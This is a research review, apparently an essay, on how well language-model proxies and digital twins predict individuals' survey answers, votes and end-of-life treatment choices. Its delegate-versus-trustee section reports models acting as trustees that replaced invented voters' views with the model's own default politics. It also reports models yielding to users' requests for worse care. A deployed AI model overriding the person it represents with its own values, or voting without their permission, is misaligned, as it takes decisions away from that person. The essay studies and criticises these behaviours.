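| Resident | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 60 | +4 | +15 | +6 | 85 |
| Omar | 60 | −6 | +3 | −2 | 55 |
| Lena | 60 | +2 | −18 | −4 | 40 |

Ruth tends to give slightly higher answers than most people, which adds 4. She cares a lot about the river, which adds 15, and she had just read about a drought, which adds 6. If she answered next month and the noise were −5 instead of 6, she would say 74.

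A proxy that answers 60 for everyone is off by 25, 5 and 20 points, so its average accuracy is about 83%, even though it uses no information about the individuals. But if an answer above 50 means a yes vote, it votes yes for all three, and Lena would have voted no. Adding the person signal doesn't correct her vote, since it moves her prediction to 62. To get her vote right, a proxy would need some information about her view of this question.

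Correlations can hide the same problem if researchers calculate them across questions instead of across people. Most people support clean water more strongly than higher bills, so a proxy that predicts only the average answer to each question will put those two in the right order for almost everyone.

### How much of the person the models find

To separate noise from stable signal, researchers need people to answer the same question twice. Twin-2K-500 includes such repeats, a median of about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 questions with ordered scales. They divided the variance around the item means (the average squared distance between each answer and the average answer to that question) into three parts. The person signal accounted for 6.4%, the person-by-item signal for 54.8%, and noise for 38.8%.

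The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, the *test-retest ceiling*, which is the most any predictor could explain. Using each person's record, GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.28%. It recovered about a third of the small person signal but only about a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal.

The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, and would have recovered more if it hadn't contained noise. So most of what the model missed was not random. But a proxy has no earlier answer to look up for a new ballot measure, and, as the warehouse and quarry votes showed, the person's answers to other questions may not be enough to predict their vote.

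Models do recover a small amount of real information about individuals. In the Columbia data, Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions so that each person's answers were compared with predictions for someone else in the study. Shuffling preserves the average and spread of the predictions for each question, so it would not have changed the score if the twins had contained no information about the people they modeled. The share of individual variation that the predictions explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% in 10,000 shuffles.

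But this small amount was not enough to beat an *item-mean baseline*, which predicts that a person will give the average of other people's answers to the same question. Ahn and colleagues compared each model with this baseline on four datasets: the Columbia studies, Twin-2K-500, a 2016 American election survey, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Individual variation the model explained |
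| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Columbia studies (GPT-4.1) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey (GPT-3) | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (a fine-tuned Qwen model) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so scores can be compared only within a row. In Twin-2K-500, the model's accuracy was 89.0% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, lower than the item-mean baseline's 92.6%.

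This baseline needs other people's answers to the question, so it can't be used on a measure nobody has been polled about. A language model can estimate the average answers without a poll, and in the Columbia data its averages correlated 0.77 with the human ones. That could help someone predict how a town will vote, but a resident who gives a proxy their vote presumably wants it to do more than vote the way the town does.

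### Are the records or the models to blame?

The models may do badly because the records contain too little information, or because the models don't use the information that is there. To test this, Ahn and colleagues fitted a *ridge regression*, a simple formula that gives each item in the record a weight and keeps the weights small to limit the effect of coincidences. For each question, they set the weights using some participants' answers to that question, then predicted the answers of people left out of the fitting.

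In the Columbia studies, the regression explained 9.0% of the individual variation and the language model explained 4.4%. In Twin-2K-500, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. The records therefore contain useful information that the language models did not extract. The comparison is uneven, because only the regression was trained on other people's answers to the question. It suggests that a proxy service might do better if it polled a few hundred residents on each new measure and learned from them how people's records relate to their votes. Still, the regression's 15.4% is only about a quarter of the 61.2% ceiling. Most of the stable signal was either missing from the records or present in a form that a simple formula couldn't capture.

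Fine-tuning made language models worse at recovering the person-by-item signal in these datasets. After the Columbia team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its recovery of that signal in the new studies fell from 4.31 percentage points of the variance to 1.71. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning lowered GPT-4.1-mini's recovery from 5.67 points to 0.52.

Fine-tuning did make the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions more like that of people's real answers. On a typical question, it rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. The model seems to have learned how much people disagree, but not which people hold which views. On the river question, a model like that would predict 85 for some residents and 40 for others instead of 60 for everyone, but it would often assign these answers to the wrong residents.

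The SocSci210 results suggest that what a model learns from fine-tuning often doesn't carry over to new questions. One version of the fine-tuned Qwen model explained 7.57% of individual variation in the 170 studies it was trained on, but 0.73% in 40 others. GPT-4o-mini explained 1.77% in those 40 studies without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning worked much better for Park and colleagues. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews, survey records and responses, and it matched 75.2% of GSS answers, more than Opus 5.5 did with the same records. But its training data included responses from the study itself, so it probably had some of the regression's advantage of access to other people's answers. A voting proxy would have that advantage only if somebody had already asked people about the measure.

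### Why policy questions did better

Recovery also varied a great deal with the subject. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions that asked whether people supported particular policies, the model recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4 percentage points of the variance, out of about 56 that were recoverable. On 29 questions about other subjects, it recovered 0.4 points out of about 50. People had stable individual views on both sets of questions, but the model could predict almost none of the individual variation outside policy.

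This is probably because the records included party and political ideology, which reveal something about a person's view of a policy but very little about their response to an unrelated puzzle or product. Ahn and colleagues can't rule out that the other records contained relevant information that the model failed to use.

The relevance of the earlier answers probably also explains much of why Park and colleagues got better results than the Columbia team. Park's survey agents had a person's answers to many other GSS questions, often on related topics, while the Columbia studies asked about matters that the 500 earlier questions hardly covered. The two teams also used different models and scores, so this comparison is only rough.

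This is fairly good news for a political proxy, since ballot measures are mostly about policy. But about three quarters of the person-by-item signal was still missing on the ten policy questions. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others, although their political outcomes included ratings such as how favourably people viewed donors to both parties. A measure about a data centre also may not follow party lines. In that case, the resident's past votes on the quarry and the bypass would be more useful to a proxy than their party.

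### Judging like the owner and sounding like the owner

Some proxies will have to judge something that is in nobody's record, such as a stranger. A few matchmaking services already let users' twins talk to each other before the users meet, to see who might get along. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested this with recordings of video calls between strangers, who had rated afterwards how much they liked each other. The researchers built twins of 710 people from each person's other calls, had the twins of 355 pairs talk, and compared the twins' ratings with the real people's.

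Averaged over both sides, the twins' ratings correlated 0.28 with how much the real pair liked each other. When the same model read a transcript of the real call instead, the correlation was only 0.32. A formula based on questionnaires and each person's past ratings reached 0.33, but the twins' conversation still contained some information that the formula lacked.

The twins were much worse at matching their particular owner's judgments. When asked, in effect, which of the two people liked the other more, they were right in 53% to 54% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. They were also too harsh, averaging about 4.4 out of 7 where people averaged 6.0. When Ye and colleagues told each twin its owner's average past rating, the twins' ratings rose to a realistic level, but mostly because they stayed close to that number. When a twin received somebody else's average instead, the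 correlation with its owner's ratings fell to almost zero. A separate formula, trained on other real calls, combined the twin's impressions with the owner's history and raised the correlation with individual ratings slightly, from 0.20 to 0.26, though the uncertainty range just includes no improvement.

Ye and colleagues also tried to make the twins talk more like their owners by training an addition to the model on people's own speech and adjusting the model's internal activity towards each person. With both changes, the correlation with real liking fell from 0.28 to 0.09. But these twins also repeated whole sentences in about 70% of their calls, so the experiment shows that conversations damaged in this way are less informative. A better imitation of someone's style might not lower the correlation.

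The interview study gives stronger evidence that style adds little. Park and colleagues scored answers to fixed questions, whereas Jarrett and colleagues scored the wording of critiques. Park and colleagues also turned each interview into bullet points that kept its content but removed the person's way of speaking. With the bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

A twin can also sound right but have the wrong opinions. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had people chat with two unnamed participants, one a person they knew and the other an impostor, and decide which was which. In one version, the impostor was an AI system built from ten years of one researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In another version, the system took the researcher's place against a human friend impersonating the researcher,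 and people chose the system as the real person in 7 of 10 rounds.

Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss, but that doesn't mean the system was indistinguishable from its owner. With only 20 rounds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The test also involved only one owner, and the chats were about things like rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, which gave the system few chances to get the owner's values wrong.

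In the Individual Turing Test, an earlier experiment that Wellyanto and colleagues describe, fine-tuning was better at capturing a person's everyday chat style, while systems that searched the person's messages did better on that person's opinions and preferences. A resident who tries out a proxy by chatting with it may therefore pick the version that sounds most like them, even if another would vote more as they would.

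### Whether stronger models help

Newer models have not reliably matched individuals better, although most of the disappointing results come from models that are no longer the best available. The Columbia team mainly used GPT-4.1 and also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, a model trained specifically to predict human behaviour. None beat GPT-4.1 overall. On the measure that Ahn and colleagues use, GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the individual variation, while GPT-5, DeepSeek and the Gemini models explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 12 behavioural studies and a survey about how Republicans and Democrats see each other. Twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying which individuals differed from the average, and newer models did not reliably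 fix this.

Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models, scored 69.4% from interviews alone, compared with 65.7% for GPT-4o on the same participants, although changes in the prompts may account for some of the gain. The records in that test were relevant to many of the questions. Nobody seems to have run Opus 5.5 on the Columbia questions, where the records were less relevant and the older models did worst. Ahn and colleagues used both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to help edit their paper, but did not test either as a stand-in for a person.

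## Repeating a person's choices or judging on their behalf

If the resident wrote last month that they would vote against the data centre, a proxy can look that up and vote no. But the resident's votes on the warehouse and the quarry fit either answer, so a proxy with only those votes needs another basis for deciding. It could act as a delegate and estimate which answer the resident would give, or as a trustee and work out which answer would be better for them. It could also abstain or ask, but if it votes without hearing from the resident, it has to take one of these roles or mix them.

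### What a representative owes

Political theorists have long used these terms for elected politicians. Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trustees in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774. He said a representative owes them his judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". James Madison, in the Federalist Papers, described representative government as citizens delegating the government to a few people they elect. He also warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", which is a good reason to hesitate to give a representative as much freedom as Burke wanted.

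Burke's argument is weaker for a personal proxy in at least one respect. A politician can't repeat all the opinions of thousands of constituents who disagree with each other, but a proxy has only one constituent and could in principle say what that person would say.

A delegate also has to use judgement on a new question, because it has to infer the resident's answer. That answer is a matter of fact, so anyone can check the inference by asking the resident. But asking doesn't settle whether a trustee was right, because the resident may be mistaken.

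### Votes for a hundred invented Americans

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared language models voting for the same people as delegates, who repeat a person's choices, and as trustees, who judge on the person's behalf. Fulay also led the proposal for AI shareholder representatives.

GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans with varied backgrounds (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models then cast votes on behalf of these people on ten contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five where experts largely agree, such as childhood vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Each policy came in two opposite wordings.

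For the delegate's vote, the researchers asked the model how the person would vote. For the trustee's vote, they asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how good a yes and a no would each be for the person. They weighed the future in two ways. In one, the model gave a short-term score and a long-term score, and the researchers chose how much each counted. In the other, the model scored six five-year periods, and each period counted for a fixed fraction of the one before it. A fraction close to one weights all the periods almost equally, while a small one gives the distant future very little weight. The trustee voted for the option with the higher weighted total.

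One of the invented voters is Maria, a Republican who works in management and looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because of her fiscal conservatism. As her trustee, it produced these scores:

| Vote | Short term | Long term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 55 | 70 |
| No | 75 | 50 |

A trustee that looked only at the short term would vote no, and one that looked only at the long term would vote yes. If the short and long term have equal weight, each option averages 62.5. Maria's vote therefore depends entirely on whether the long term gets more than half the weight, and the researchers set that weight without any information about how much Maria cares about the future.

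When the researchers gave most of the weight to the long term, the votes on contested policies moved towards each model's default.

| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On a proposal to increase immigration into the United States, average support across the four models rose from 59% to 92%.

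Republican profiles accounted for much of the change. On contested policies, the models cast 19% of these profiles' votes in line with the default when acting as delegates and nearly 62% when acting as trustees. Democratic profiles moved slightly in the other direction, from 92% to 86%. The gap between the two parties shrank from 73 percentage points to about 24. Profiles of people earning under $50,000 also moved much more than those of people earning over $100,000.

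On policies where experts agree, the trustees' votes were usually closer to the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception. On a proposal to raise tariffs, which most economists oppose, its votes matched the experts' view for 64% of profiles as a delegate and 3% as a trustee. Its answers also changed with the wording, and Fulay and colleagues suspect the model was too weak to produce reliable scores.

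### Better judgement or the model's own opinion?

A trustee that ignored the voter and fell back on the model's default would have produced the apparent trade-off between making better decisions on settled questions and imposing the model's politics on disputed ones. This is because the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on nearly all the settled questions. Showing that trustees judge well would require testing them on questions where the model's default is wrong.

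The wording of the trustee prompts may also explain part of the shift. They asked what would benefit the person, and one of them specified money, relationships, happiness and career. Margaret, another Republican profile, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it favoured the pension by a wide margin because she could use the money. A trustee told to serve Margaret's values instead of her finances might well have opposed the pension.

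The minimum wage results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet opposed an increase by default, but it supported one for 72% of profiles as a trustee, compared with 64% as a delegate. As a trustee, it therefore moved away from its default and towards a policy that would raise many people's pay. Immigration is harder to explain this way, since few of the profiles would gain from it so directly. Both causes probably contribute, but the experiment can't show how much each one does.

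The experiment also did not measure fidelity, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can ask Margaret how she would vote, so the delegate's predictions may be as wrong as the trustee's. The experiment does show that the same model, with the same biography, often votes differently when its instructions change. The models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with real voters or current models. Stronger models may still have the problem, because in this experiment each company's larger model moved further towards its default than the smaller one did.

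### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Doctors and families have faced the same choice for much longer. A patient in a coma can't say whether to continue treatment. Most people leave no written instructions, and those who do often haven't covered the situation that arises. A voter's proxy can abstain, but somebody has to decide for the patient, because withholding treatment is also a decision.

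Medical ethics has two standards for the *surrogate*, the person who decides in the patient's place. *Substituted judgement* means trying to make the decision the patient would have made. *Best interests* means choosing what is best for the patient's well-being, and it traditionally applies when nobody knows what the patient would have wanted. Broadly, the surrogate acts as a delegate under substituted judgement and as a trustee under best interests.

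Many surrogates act as trustees whatever the official standard is. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. A surrogate's own wishes thus influence decisions much as a model's default does.

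### How often surrogates are right

To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers ask people who can still make their own decisions what treatment they would want if they no longer could, then ask each person's surrogate to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a 2006 systematic review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, nearly all about treatment that would save or prolong life. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

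Later work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies of patients with cognitive impairment, found a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

An AI proxy that beat 68% or 71% would not necessarily reflect its owner's particular wishes, because a surrogate can score highly by predicting what almost everybody wants. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about strokes. Surrogates predicted 96% of patients' answers correctly when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so surrogates who always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Only one of the five patients who would have refused it had a surrogate who predicted this. Across all four scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but *kappa*, a measure on which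 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, never rose above 0.18.

The 2006 review found that discussing these decisions beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate, although the dementia review includes two small studies in which it did. According to *I Wish I Knew*, surrogates who have discussed the patient's wishes are less likely to say they don't know what the patient would want, but they may be no better at predicting it. Similarly, someone who spends hours talking to a proxy could come away sure that it understands them, even if it has become no better at predicting their choices.

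According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, roughly 30% of patients also change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody could have predicted, so no surrogate or algorithm could be right every time. This doesn't limit a predictor's accuracy to 70%, because the figure is a share of patients, not of answers.

### Predicting patients' preferences by algorithm

Shalowitz and colleagues also asked whether a simple rule could replace the surrogate's guess. Surveys showed that most Americans want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. Applied to every patient, that rule matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios, which were easier than most. The rule used only the patient's medical situation. It did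 well by predicting the usual answer, as did the item-mean baseline that beat language models at predicting survey answers.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, people usually credit the formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor* to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who published it in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then using the results to predict a particular patient's preferences from characteristics such as age and religion. Critics objected that a patient's age is not their reason for refusing a ventilator. They argued that a decision based on what similar people want would not respect the patient as an individual, even if the prediction was right.

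In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4, to answer this objection. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as their writing or earlier treatment choices, to predict what the patient would choose.

Nobody has yet shown that this works better than the alternatives. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the team has not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest evidence comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a study by a group that included two critics of the P4, Starke and Jox. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary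 resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a heart that has stopped. One model used only demographic details, another what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted better than the participants' own partners.

This is a success, but it doesn't show that personal information is necessary. The demographic model also beat the partners, and it used no information that only a partner would have.

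Language models have reached a similar score. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given some of a patient's choices between treatments and predicted others with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* points out that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which patients had very similar preferences. It is therefore unclear whether models can predict the choices of patients who differ from one another.

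*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation. The difference is partly cultural and partly due to historical mistrust of medicine. A predictor trained on hospital records would reproduce this difference without accounting for the reasons, and could wrongly predict that a Black patient wanted resuscitation because of what other Black patients had chosen.

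*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a more basic problem. If the patient's messages contain clear evidence of what they wanted, the family and doctors can read it themselves, and if not, the model has nothing relevant to work with. This argument seems to overlook evidence that is relevant but not clear. If the resident had voted yes on the small factory, none of the three votes would have been about the data centre, but together they would have implied a yes. The objection does apply to a patient whose record has no bearing on the decision. A model would still produce a fluent answer, and the family might not realise that it came from the model's default.

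### Training a proxy for one's own care

For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in Singapore where 15 people aged 40 and over tried training a proxy. Most had experience of serious illness, their own or a relative's. Six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

Each participant told the system, ACPAgent, which daily activities they valued, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing at the bedside. For each scenario, they recorded whether they would want CPR before seeing ACPAgent's recommendation and reasoning. They then said whether they agreed and gave feedback, which the researchers added to the prompt for the next scenario. ACPAgent used GPT-4o without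 fine-tuning.

After reading ACPAgent's reasons, participants agreed with its recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those 65 cases, the person had just chosen the opposite, so ACPAgent matched participants' first choices in only 56 cases (about 75%). NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about developing the idea further, repeats the 86.7% figure as the result of an early prototype.

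Even that number is weak evidence of how well ACPAgent knew its users. A system that gave everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 decisions that Sim and colleagues published, three fewer than ACPAgent. The comparison slightly favours that system, because its answers come from the same 15 people's choices it is tested on. Even so, with so few people, a difference of three could easily be chance.

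The nine reversals could mean that ACPAgent helped people think. One participant said it gave her words for what she was feeling, and another felt it was training her to plan properly. The participants may instead have deferred to a confident explanation on a subject that many of them found difficult. Asking them again a month later, without the explanation, would have helped show which had happened. Judged by stated preference, all nine recommendations were errors. They could count as successes only if the participants' new answers were their considered judgements.

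Participants disagreed about how much authority such a system should have. Some wanted it only to ask good questions or to prepare them for talking to their family. Others wanted it to defend their wishes against relatives, or to act for them with a human's approval. One man said his mother had asked for a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A proxy that repeated her request would have served her better than he did, even though he knew her well. But another participant wanted a person to witness the process, and said her confidence would depend on how recently and how deeply she had tested the system.

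### Protecting people from their own mistakes

The argument for a trustee is most convincing when someone has a clear goal and a false belief about how to reach it. Suppose the resident opposes the data centre only because they think it will discharge chemicals into the river, but it won't. A yes vote would then serve the resident's values better than the no vote they would cast today.

The trustee in this example takes the resident's concern for the river as given and corrects a fact, so it doesn't have to decide what is good for the resident. Maria, by contrast, may know exactly what universal healthcare would do for her parents and still give more weight to limited government. A trustee that votes yes has then replaced her weighting with its own. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's values can't be distinguished from their mistakes by behaviour alone, so a trustee could easily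 treat an unusual value as an error to correct.

Whether the proxy can talk to the person also matters. It can tell the resident about the chemicals and ask again, which protects them from the mistake and leaves the decision with them. Nobody can consult a patient in a coma, so the case for acting on the patient's behalf is much stronger.

A delegate that only tries to please may repeat a passing impulse or follow the wrong person. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models as advisers in cases where a user asked for worse care than the recommended option, sometimes with an appeal to fear or guilt. The models sometimes went along with the request. In some versions, the user was the patient's adult child. A delegate in that position could represent the anxious relative instead of the patient, who has to live with the result.

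### Whose values the trustee applies

Opponents of trustees argue that a model asked to judge what is best for someone will mostly apply its own values. The experiment with invented voters gives this some support, especially its finding that Republican and Democratic profiles became more alike. If those votes had been real, they would have left out some of the disagreement that an election is supposed to settle.

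Human surrogates also let their own wishes influence their decisions, but each family does so in its own way, so some of those errors will cancel out across many families. If thousands of people use proxies built on the same model, the same bias enters all their votes. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general move towards trustees could give the companies that develop the models a great deal of power over decisions. Delegates can carry this bias too, since digital twins also stayed close to their model's default. But a delegate that does this is failing at its task, and comparing its votes with the person's answers would reveal the failure, whereas the same vote from a trustee could be defended as good judgement.

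A trustee can also take too narrow a view of what is good for someone. One woman in the ACPAgent workshops chose CPR in most scenarios, although she knew that it seldom works. Her husband had died, and she wanted her children to feel that they had tried. A trustee that scored only the benefit to her would probably refuse CPR and miss what she cared about most. So would a delegate that had only her answers about pain and cost, because the right decision depends on a reason she gave in conversation.

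### Whether a correct prediction is enough

A neighbour who knows the resident well enough to predict every vote is still not entitled to fill in the resident's ballot. The same seems true of a proxy, even one that never makes a mistake, because the right to vote includes the right to be the one who decides.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. Better prediction helps only with the factual question. Someone who thinks the family should decide, or that the patient's welfare matters more than their former wishes, could accept that a prediction is accurate and still reject the decision based on it.

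Some people who have acted as surrogates take that position. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 of them. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use a predictor, because they based decisions on the patient's best interests.

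Another objection, from Starke and Jox, is that respecting a patient means applying the reasoning behind the patient's preferences, which takes a rich knowledge of the person's life that a language model can't have. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues answer that whether a model can have this knowledge depends on what counts as understanding, and that people don't always form preferences by reasoning. They also point out that uncertainty about an incapacitated patient's wishes affects every method, because the patient can't confirm the answer and even one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. The realistic choice for such patients is therefore between a predictor and a relative who may be right about 70% of the time.

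That defence doesn't apply to voting. The resident is awake and able to answer, so a proxy that votes on a prediction alone is bypassing someone it could have asked. It needs the resident's permission to act with their authority, however accurate its predictions have been.

People can give permission in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting patients state in their written instructions whether they would want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. Earp and colleagues report that others have proposed having the P4 draft those instructions while the patient can still read and correct them. The prediction then only has to be good enough to be worth editing, because the patient's approval gives the document its authority. Similarly, a voting proxy could show its owner a proposed ballot or act under a standing permission for certain kinds of question.

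A person would have to give a trustee more specific permission than they would give a delegate. They expect a delegate to vote as they would have, and can object to any vote that differs. With a trustee, they agree to votes they might disagree with, so they need to know beforehand which questions the trustee may decide that way, what it counts as a benefit, and how much weight it gives to the future.

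## Simulating how a person would deliberate

A proxy could also aim for the resident's considered judgement, voting as they would after a weekend of hearings. It would then have to predict the resident's initial views and how evidence and other people would change them. Researchers can test such predictions against real groups that answered the same questions before and after deliberating, though whether anyone can delegate deliberation at all is a separate question.

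### Deliberative polls

Much of this data comes from *deliberative polls*, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups. Participants also question experts who disagree with each other, then take the survey again. Average opinions often change substantially, and on complex policy questions political opponents can move closer together.

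The second survey records what people concluded, so it can serve as the ground truth for a simulation. The first survey records the same people's initial views, and the simulation has to reproduce the change between the two.

Some of that change would happen without deliberation, since people also give different answers when nothing has happened between surveys. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three deliberative events, some of which had a control group that took both surveys but received no briefing or discussion. Changes in the control group show how much opinions would have changed without deliberation.

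### What a simulation has to beat

The simplest prediction is that nobody will change their mind. A slightly better one may be that everybody's view will shift by the group's average change. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena rate their support for the data centre from 0 to 100 before and after the hearings, and vote yes if their rating is above 50.

| Resident | Before | After | Prediction from no change | Prediction from average change (−10) |
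| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 58 | 38 | 58 | 48 |
| Omar | 45 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| Lena | 75 | 55 | 75 | 65 |

Predicting no change is off by about 17 points on average and gets only Lena's vote right. Predicting the average change is off by about 13 points and gets Ruth's vote right too, but it predicts the wrong direction for Omar. Avoiding that error would take knowledge of how Omar responds to arguments. If a proxy is no more accurate than predicting the average change, its results don't show that it has this kind of knowledge.

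The average change is known only if someone has already held a real deliberation on the question. Otherwise, a proxy's prediction should at least be more accurate than assuming its owner's views will stay the same.

### Separating the effect of other people

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a simulated public. The agents must hold opinions in the same proportions as the population they represent, both overall and within each demographic group. They must also respond to one another, so that the discussion affects their conclusions.

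To test representation, the researchers gave six language models 640 invented Korean profiles and asked them to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. The shares choosing each position differed from the survey results by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, was off by 31. Where the survey showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, GPT-6-sol's agents matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

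The researchers then had the agents debate in groups of six, with three starting on each side. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds, and answered the policy question privately before the debate and after each round. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides, depending on the question, and most groups ended with a clear majority. The agents responded to each other's points more often as the debate went on.

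The agents may have persuaded each other, or they might have changed sides without hearing anyone. To check, Jang and colleagues ran the same agents in *sealed monologues*, where each agent sees only its own earlier statements. Across the six models, agents changed sides in 39% to 44% of cases, compared with 41% to 50% in the debates. In five of the models, the groups ended with almost the same average split in the monologues as in the debates. Asking GPT-6-sol's agents the question again, with no speeches, changed 16% of their answers.

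Hearing other agents had a small effect, changing a group's final count by about 0.3 agents out of six beyond the difference between two runs of the same monologues. Most of this effect came from the one question on which GPT-6-sol's agents had initially disagreed.

A single line in the prompt stating the agent's starting position mattered far more. Without it, about half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides. When the line appeared once, before the first round, at most 1% did. With the line, the other models' agents also changed sides much less often, in 1% to 27% of cases. A developer could therefore make the resident seem open-minded by leaving their current view out of the prompt, or stubborn by including it.

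Someone reading the debate would not notice the problem. Groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as the others on most measures of discussion quality, such as how well agents justified their positions.

### Rerunning a real poll

In 2017, a deliberative poll in South Korea asked citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real respondents' records, which gave each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side wanted to resume construction.

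| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

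The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. Assuming that the panel's first result would not change would have given a final error of 2.2 points, compared with 10.1 for the closest simulation.

That comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the no-change prediction starts from the panel's real opinions, which the agents had to guess. DeepSeek's agents came close to the panel's change in opinion, with support for resuming rising by 1.9 points overall, compared with 2.2 for the panel. But their support started 28 points too low, and a prediction of no change was closer to the panel's change than any of the other five models were.

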